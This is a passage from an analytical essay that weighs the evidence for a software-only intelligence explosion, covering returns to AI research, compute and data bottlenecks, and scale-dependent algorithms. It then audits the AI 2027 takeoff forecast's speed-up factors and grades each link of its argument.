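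Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of machine learning lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are roughly 0.7 to 2.1 for image recognition, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning, and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, the only interval entirely above 1.

These intervals leave out some of the uncertainty. A count of authors in one field misses ideas borrowed from other fields, and a wider count includes people whose work had no effect. One average growth rate also can't separate λ from β, although the speed of the acceleration depends on both. The growth rate is also disputed, and replacing threefold yearly progress with the tenfold guess in the Epoch AI essay would roughly double *r*. But training compute grew quickly throughout the period, and any progress that depended on that growth makes *r* look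 higher than it would be on fixed hardware.

### Computing power for experiments

The model above includes researchers but leaves out computing power. AI researchers need a lot of it to test their ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

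Kwa's formula gives research labour an exponent of 0.55 when computing power stays the same. If *r* describes labour and compute together, the condition for acceleration becomes 0.55*r* > 1, so *r* has to exceed 1.8. Only the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is above that threshold. A common alternative is to set the exponent equal to labour's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model, in which case *r* would have to exceed 3.

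Both versions still allow labour to replace compute without limit. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to test this using changes in the relative price of researchers and compute at AI companies, and got opposite results from two analyses. In one, labour could readily replace compute, so a growing AI workforce could sustain progress. In the other, the two were complements, so extra researchers soon had too little compute to be useful.

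The difference comes from how the analysis counts experiments. Suppose a company's computing power and its largest training run both grow tenfold. If experiments are counted by raw compute, the company can do ten times as many. But if an experiment is informative only when it is close to the size of the largest run, the company can do no more than before. Based on the limited data available, Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-only explosion is impossible in the second case. More efficient algorithms don't remove the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but also improve the frontier model that an experiment has to resemble.

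If labour and compute are complements, a fixed supply of compute can limit research effort no matter how much labour is added. For example, if research effort is the harmonic mean of the two, and they start out equal, an unlimited supply of AI researchers only doubles that effort.

Small experiments can be informative, as OpenAI's forecasts from much smaller models showed. Automated researchers could also plan experiments better, stop failing ones early, and work on prompts and tools that need little compute. But according to Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 and is cited in the Epoch AI essay, many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. How often that happens is probably the most important unknown in the argument.

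### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

The value of past discoveries may also depend on having more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute. The Epoch AI essay adds that the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for most of the measured gain. The many smaller inventions since then contributed little, and their benefits didn't grow with scale.

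If that pattern holds at the frontier, much of the apparently steady flow of discoveries came from applying a few old ideas with more compute. That source of progress would stop in a software-only loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm is useless until someone has enough compute to exploit it. They also suggest a less worrying explanation, that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. On fixed hardware, researchers might look for different algorithms.

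Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the effect lowers *r* but thinks the reduction is small. The bias depends on how much compute grows between the discovery of an algorithm and the measurement of its benefit. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. The company could remove the bias by training a model with the new algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If matching that model with the old algorithms would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

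That modest correction would still lower *r* by about a quarter, from 1.9 to 1.4 or from 1.2 to 0.9. When the estimates are this close to 1, even a small bias can change whether *r* appears to be above or below it. Davidson's reply also concerns measurements that companies probably make every few months and don't publish. The public estimates of *r* use trends over many years, during which compute grew enormously, so their bias could be much larger.

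### Data

In the experiments by Patel and Han, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold, so data supplied about two-thirds of the gain, measured in doublings. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on the whole web, using a filter trained to pick out text that makes models better. The two kinds of progress were largely independent, so better data also helped old models.

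This could limit a loop, because filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so much. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. However, testing filters is a well-defined task with a measurable result, and Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers should be good at it. Models can also produce their own training data in subjects with a good verifier. In biology, verifying an answer may require a slow experiment with real cells, so a loop might accelerate in some subjects while others lag.

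The 3.7-fold figure probably understates the value of the work on models. Patel and Han explain that much of that work kept very large training runs from breaking down, and small experiments don't measure this as an efficiency gain.

### Training time and tasks that resist automation

A frontier training run can take three months or more. If every generation of models took three months, a thousandfold gain in efficiency within a year would require each generation to be 5.6 times as efficient as the last. At today's pace of threefold a year, each generation would be about 1.3 times as efficient as the last.

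*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues more generally that progress can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time for one trip around the loop shrinks towards zero, however large each improvement is. The standard model predicts infinite progress at a finite date whenever *r* is above 1. If training time has a floor, the most extreme versions of an intelligence explosion are therefore impossible. A fast takeoff could still happen, because it needs only a very large gain in a year.

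A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. In an example from Forethought, a 30-fold gain makes the next training run a third as long and leaves a tenfold gain for improving the model. Measured in doublings, about a third of the progress goes to shortening training. Companies can also keep improving an existing model through post-training, though nobody knows how much better this can make it.

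Tasks that AI can't do may also limit the loop, as Amdahl's law implies. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the tasks that AI hasn't improved. Progress also stalls when there is little room left for improvement. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

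The basic model leaves this out because it starts when AI can already do everything. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the two kinds of progress separately. Greater capability lets AI take on more research tasks, while greater efficiency gets more work from each chip on the tasks it has already taken on. Neither can substitute for the other. When the model is calibrated to recent data, capability appears to be improving fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, while efficiency is at the borderline. An acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations.

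### Whether the loop is five to ten times too weak

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, on current data, the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. Naam still expects very rapid progress, but thinks that ideas are getting harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

Naam's chart appears to be based on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who reach a milder conclusion. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the returns to research are 1. They estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's ECI. On these figures, the loop can sustain itself only if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

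Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the ECI rose by 16 points. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over that period, as their survey answers suggest, each point was worth 9 per cent. The loop would then be less than two times too weak. But the survey figure is probably too high, and smaller gains give a larger shortfall:

| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Rise per point | How many times too weak |
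|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 9% | 1.8 |
| 2-fold | 4.4% | 3.6 |
| 1.6-fold | 3.0% | 5.2 |
| 1.3-fold | 1.7% | 9.4 |

Naam's range therefore corresponds to a 1.3- to 1.6-fold rise, about what METR's figures imply AI contributed to the recent acceleration. That range is quite plausible as a description of the past two years.

It is a weaker guide to what comes next, because the table spreads the gain evenly over 16 points, although AI was of little use to researchers at the start of the period. If productivity doubled over just the last four points, each point raised it by 19 per cent, and the loop has already passed the threshold. The assumption about returns also matters. If software efficiency is rising tenfold a year and research effort only threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the fourfold gain from the survey would be enough. But research effort may be rising much faster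 than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The biggest problem is that these figures describe a loop in which people still do much of the work. In the model, the loop strengthens as more of the research budget goes into running AI systems, and it becomes self-sustaining at a strength of 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite data implying that one more ECI point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If running AI takes 10 per cent of the budget, the loop's strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, which matches Naam's estimate. At 100 per cent, it would be between 1 and 2, close to the range of Ho and Whitfill's *r*. But if experiments took two-thirds of the budget, the strength could not exceed about 0.65.

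Full automation could thus make the loop several times stronger without any new discovery, but the need for experiments could still keep it below the threshold. No company has published how it divides its research budget between the two.

### Experiments that would settle r

A company could measure λ and β directly by giving several teams of AI agents the same starting model and the same fixed amount of computing power, varying the number of agents per team, and recording how fast each team improves the software. Comparing the teams gives λ, and the slowdown within a team of constant size gives β. For example, if a team four times as large progresses twice as fast, λ is 0.5. If a team's growth rate also halves each time its software doubles in efficiency, β is 1 and, with λ at 0.5, *r* is 0.5. Since the computing power stays fixed, the result would already include the limit on experiments.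 Repeating the test with larger training runs would show whether *r* changes with scale.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar trial, in which a company randomly assigns different amounts of labour and compute to its research teams. They also suggest a much cheaper substitute: asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective, and people have misjudged how AI affects their own work before, but no such survey exists yet.

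Measuring efficiency better should probably come first. In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than researcher labour, compute and the other parameters combined. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing Davidson's comparison of new and old algorithms at the same scale, which would take one additional training run at last year's size.

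### Grade and missing step

The claim that fully automated research would keep accelerating on fixed hardware is graded *argument only*. The estimates of *r* make it plausible, but they are based on the work of human researchers who had more computing power every year.

AI systems have yet to run a frontier research programme by themselves and, with no additional chips, double the efficiency of their software several times in a row, each time faster than the last.

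## Auditing a complete scenario: a worked example

The *Takeoff Forecast* published with AI 2027 depends on that kind of acceleration, but its early steps have much better evidence. It is a good scenario to audit because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a number for every step, so anyone can change a number and see how the dates change.

### From research years to calendar months

The forecast has four milestones. A *superhuman coder* does all the coding in AI research as well as a company's best programmer and 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 times as many of these coders as it has human researchers, using 5 per cent of its computing power. A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same standard for the whole research job, including choosing the experiments. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is better than the best human researcher by a wider margin than the best human researcher is better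 than the company's median researcher. *Superintelligence* is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years people would need without AI help, with a fixed staff and supply of chips. For each milestone, they also estimated a speed-up factor, which is how much faster software improves with AI than without it.

| Milestone | Speed-up factor | Human-only years to the next milestone | Calendar time |
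|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 1.9 months |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

Four years of work at five times the normal speed would take 9.6 months. The first step takes less than that because the speed-up factor rises from 5 to 25 along the way. If it rises exponentially from *a* to *b* over *H* human-only years, the calendar time is

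t = H · (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the first step, this is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61, or 0.4 years. The three steps together take about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland took March 2027 as the date of the first superhuman coder, so superintelligence would arrive in January 2028.

Their own simulation gave a median of April 2028. It draws each estimate from a wide range, and the possible delays are much longer than the possible savings, so the median for the whole takeoff is longer than the sum of the steps' medians. The 80 per cent interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The scenario's dates are therefore one fairly fast outcome among many. A note later added to AI 2027 explains that its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

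### Where the speed-up factors come from

The factor of 5 is the product of several guesses. With coding about 100 times faster, a company could concentrate its chips on one urgent project at a time (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2) and waste less computing power (1.2 to 2). With two smaller adjustments, the product is 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded this down to 5, partly because the same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high.

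Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on surveys for that milestone instead. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of their own time. From two informal polls, the pair guessed that this would cut the researchers' pace to 22 per cent of what it would otherwise be, for a net speed-up of about 7. (The formula in their footnote gives 26 per cent, which would make the speed-up nearly 8.) They then allowed for more copies, better researchers and less diversity of thought, and got a speed-up of 26. A separate survey of five current or former employees of AI companies led to an estimate of 24.

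The factors of 250 and 2,000 have the weakest basis. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight acquaintances who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which 3.25 came from choosing better experiments. They defined the step to a superintelligent AI researcher as two further jumps of this size. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, this raises the factor from 25 to 250. A similar argument raises it by another factor of 8, to 2,000. Both figures extrapolate from a difference among human researchers to abilities far beyond those of the best human.

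*When Decades Become Days*, a critique of the scenario, accepts that AI tools will speed up research but calls a 2,500-fold speed-up "colossal" and asks what activities could go that much faster. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* made a related objection about bottlenecks, but its author accepted in the comments that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply to such objections that an AI that picks experiments twice as valuable doubles the pace even if no task gets faster. This is correct, but it makes the later factors depend on research judgement far better than any human's, and the best current evidence shows only that Claude can often improve on a researcher's known mistakes.

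### Which links carry the result

| Link | Mechanism | Grade of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Companies build a superhuman coder | Training on checked answers, with tasks that people supply | *Frontier demonstration in leading general models* |
| They can run enough copies of it | Cheap copies | *Demonstration at the size and speed the scenario needs* |
| It makes research five times as fast | AI speeds up AI research | *Frontier demonstration in leading general models*, but at about twofold |
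| It leads to a superhuman AI researcher | AI does AI research unaided | *Narrow demonstration in a full-size system* |
| That leads to a superintelligent AI researcher on the same chips | A loop that keeps accelerating | *Argument only* |
| That leads to superintelligence | The same loop, plus transfer from AI research to every other subject | *Argument only* |

The two links graded *argument only* cover 114 of the 118 human-only years. If the speed-up factor stayed at 25 after the superhuman AI researcher arrived, the takeoff would last five years instead of ten months. If it never rose above 5, the takeoff would last 24 years. The scenario's speed therefore comes almost entirely from the later speed-up factors.

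Several well-known mechanisms contribute little or nothing to the forecast. Grokking doesn't appear in the calculation, so proof that large models never grok wouldn't change any of the dates. Sudden emergence appears only as a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. Learning efficiently from little data, which is close to in-context learning, appears only as an ability the first superhuman coder might lack. A compute overhang only provides the chips to run the copies, because the forecast includes no sudden discovery that makes old chips far more valuable.

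### Rerunning the calculation

Halving the factors of 25, 250 and 2,000 doubles the length of the last two steps and adds about six weeks to the first. The takeoff then takes 17 months.

Testing the returns to research effort, *r*, takes a different formula. By their estimate, the superhuman AI researcher arrives after the equivalent of about 15 years of research at the 2025 pace, and research then proceeds at 25 such years per calendar year. If each doubling of cumulative research raises the speed-up factor by *r* doublings, the time from there until the factor reaches *M* is

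t = (15/25) · [(M/25)^((1 − r)/r) − 1] / (1 − r)

| Assumption | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original factors | July 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| Later factors halved | September 2027 | April 2028 | August 2028 |
| r = 1.2 | July 2027 | July 2028 | February 2029 |
| r = 0.9 | July 2027 | April 2029 | April 2031 |
| r = 0.7 | July 2027 | December 2030 | August 2038 |
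| Factor stays at 25 | July 2027 | April 2028 | February 2032 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland derived an *r* of about 4 and contrasted it with Davidson's 1.2. They argue that estimates like Davidson's miss new abilities that older methods could not reach with any amount of compute. For example, they say Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without playing as well as the best programs. But their later speed-up factors are lower than an *r* of 4 implies, and the original dates correspond to an *r* of about 2.2 in this formula.

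With *r* at 0.9 the acceleration dies away, but superintelligence still arrives about four years after the superhuman coder because the initial factor of 25 is so large. That factor deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress only two to three times as fast if no further acceleration followed. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 25 applies to software alone, but by their own rule of thumb it would still make overall progress about 12 times as fast.

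None of the reruns gives a takeoff of a year or less. Halving three guessed numbers is enough to remove the fast takeoff, even if every mechanism in the forecast is accepted, though 17 months would still be alarmingly quick.

### The record by late 2026

No superhuman coder exists yet, so only the scenario's account of the period before takeoff can be compared with events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July. At 65 per cent, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

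The forecasts behind the scenario have changed several times, in both directions. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change came partly from new data on time horizons and partly from a judgement that an automated coder needs to handle one-year tasks rather than three-year ones, because Claude Opus 4.6 had been so impressive. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, amounts to full automation, and they preferred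 to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

METR's report on Anthropic then caused the largest revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4 per cent even in their most aggressive forecast. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

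The scenario therefore looks too fast on benchmarks, much too fast on the length of real research tasks, and too slow on acceleration. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths at 80 per cent success are 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. The acceleration matters most for the forecast's early steps. If software normally supplies half of AI progress, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up means that software is improving 2.4 times as fast, so a fivefold speed-up from a superhuman coder no longer seems far-fetched. But the evidence for this acceleration comes from METR's heavily redacted report on one company.

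Forecasters who take the report seriously still disagree about what it implies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50 per cent. Davidson thinks the report is strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, describes a debate in which Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leads to AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent.

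### Cotra's shorter chain

A day after METR's report came out, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted parts. The argument has five steps:

1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and AI is the main reason.
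2. Progress comes from both training compute and better software. Compute has not sped up, so software must be improving by more than twice its old pace, perhaps two to three times after allowing for uncertainty about AI's share.
3. Finding better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
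4. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, so AI must now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten.
5. Better models will multiply labour further, which will produce better models sooner.

Staff in informal polls at Anthropic reported a 12-fold gain, which is consistent with the fourth step. But the squaring magnifies any error in the first step. If software supplies half of normal progress, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace becomes about 2.6 to 25 for labour.

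Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the assumption that computing power for experiments grew at its usual rate. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive. Tadepalli calculates that if the supply grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli also finds the polls implausible, because even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40 per cent of headcount, which suggests a gain of about 1.3-fold. But OpenAI asked them to compare current models with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI, so this figure excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave.

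The first four steps estimate how much AI helps now, and "AI speeds up AI research" already has a frontier grade. The fifth step has not yet been graded. On the evidence so far it is *argument only*, because no measurement in the argument shows that the next improvement in models will raise the pace by more than the last one did. The conclusion also depends on skill at AI research leading to superiority at everything else.

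A small calculation shows how much depends on the fifth step. In one of their model runs, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI was progressing at 1.2 times its ordinary pace in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. Two different curves fit both points exactly. If the pace grows exponentially, it reaches 3.4 times the ordinary pace by November 2027, and the 12 months to that date contain about two and a half years of ordinary progress. If only the part above 1 grows exponentially, which is how they extrapolated programmers' gains in August, the pace reaches 9.6 times and the same 12 months contain about four years of ordinary progress. After two years, the totals are about 7 and 44 years.

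### Combining the grades

A chain of required links can't have a higher grade than its weakest link, so both the takeoff forecast and Cotra's extrapolation are graded *argument only*. The grade describes the evidence and is not a probability, since a well-reasoned argument can be likely to be right before anyone has tested it.

People who want a probability often multiply the chances of all the links as if they were independent. Suppose the last two links of the takeoff forecast each have a 50 per cent chance of holding, and both depend on whether *r* is high enough. Multiplying gives 25 per cent, but if a high *r* guarantees both links and a low *r* rules out both, the right answer is 50 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for some of this by giving the human-only times for different steps a correlation of 0.8, so a simulation in which the early research is hard usually finishes slowly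 too. Another solution is to estimate the chance of each link assuming the one before it has held. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), for example, METR asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely the pace of AI progress was to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers by 2027.

The probabilities of alternative routes should be added rather than multiplied. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe four ways to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher: the coder may already be one (15 per cent), it may need new training tasks (25 per cent), it may need tasks that also take much more compute (30 per cent), or it may need a scientific advance (30 per cent). These are different cases of a single link in the scenario. Any one of them is enough, and their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Multiplying them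 would give a meaningless 0.3 per cent. Evidence against sudden emergence would weaken only the first route.

The most tempting error is to treat strong evidence for an early step as evidence for a later one. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns that delegating tasks to AI, automating them, automating the whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are different things. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster.

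The November forecasts are vulnerable to this error. AI that could automate all white-collar work could presumably also do AI research. A 35 to 65 per cent chance of such AI before 2028 therefore implies at least as high a chance that, if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, AI able to automate all white-collar work will follow by the end of that year. As Tadepalli argues, METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and give no reason to think that this later step will be quick. They should not change the view of someone who already expected progress to stall at that step, for example because other fields need data that only slow experiments can supply.
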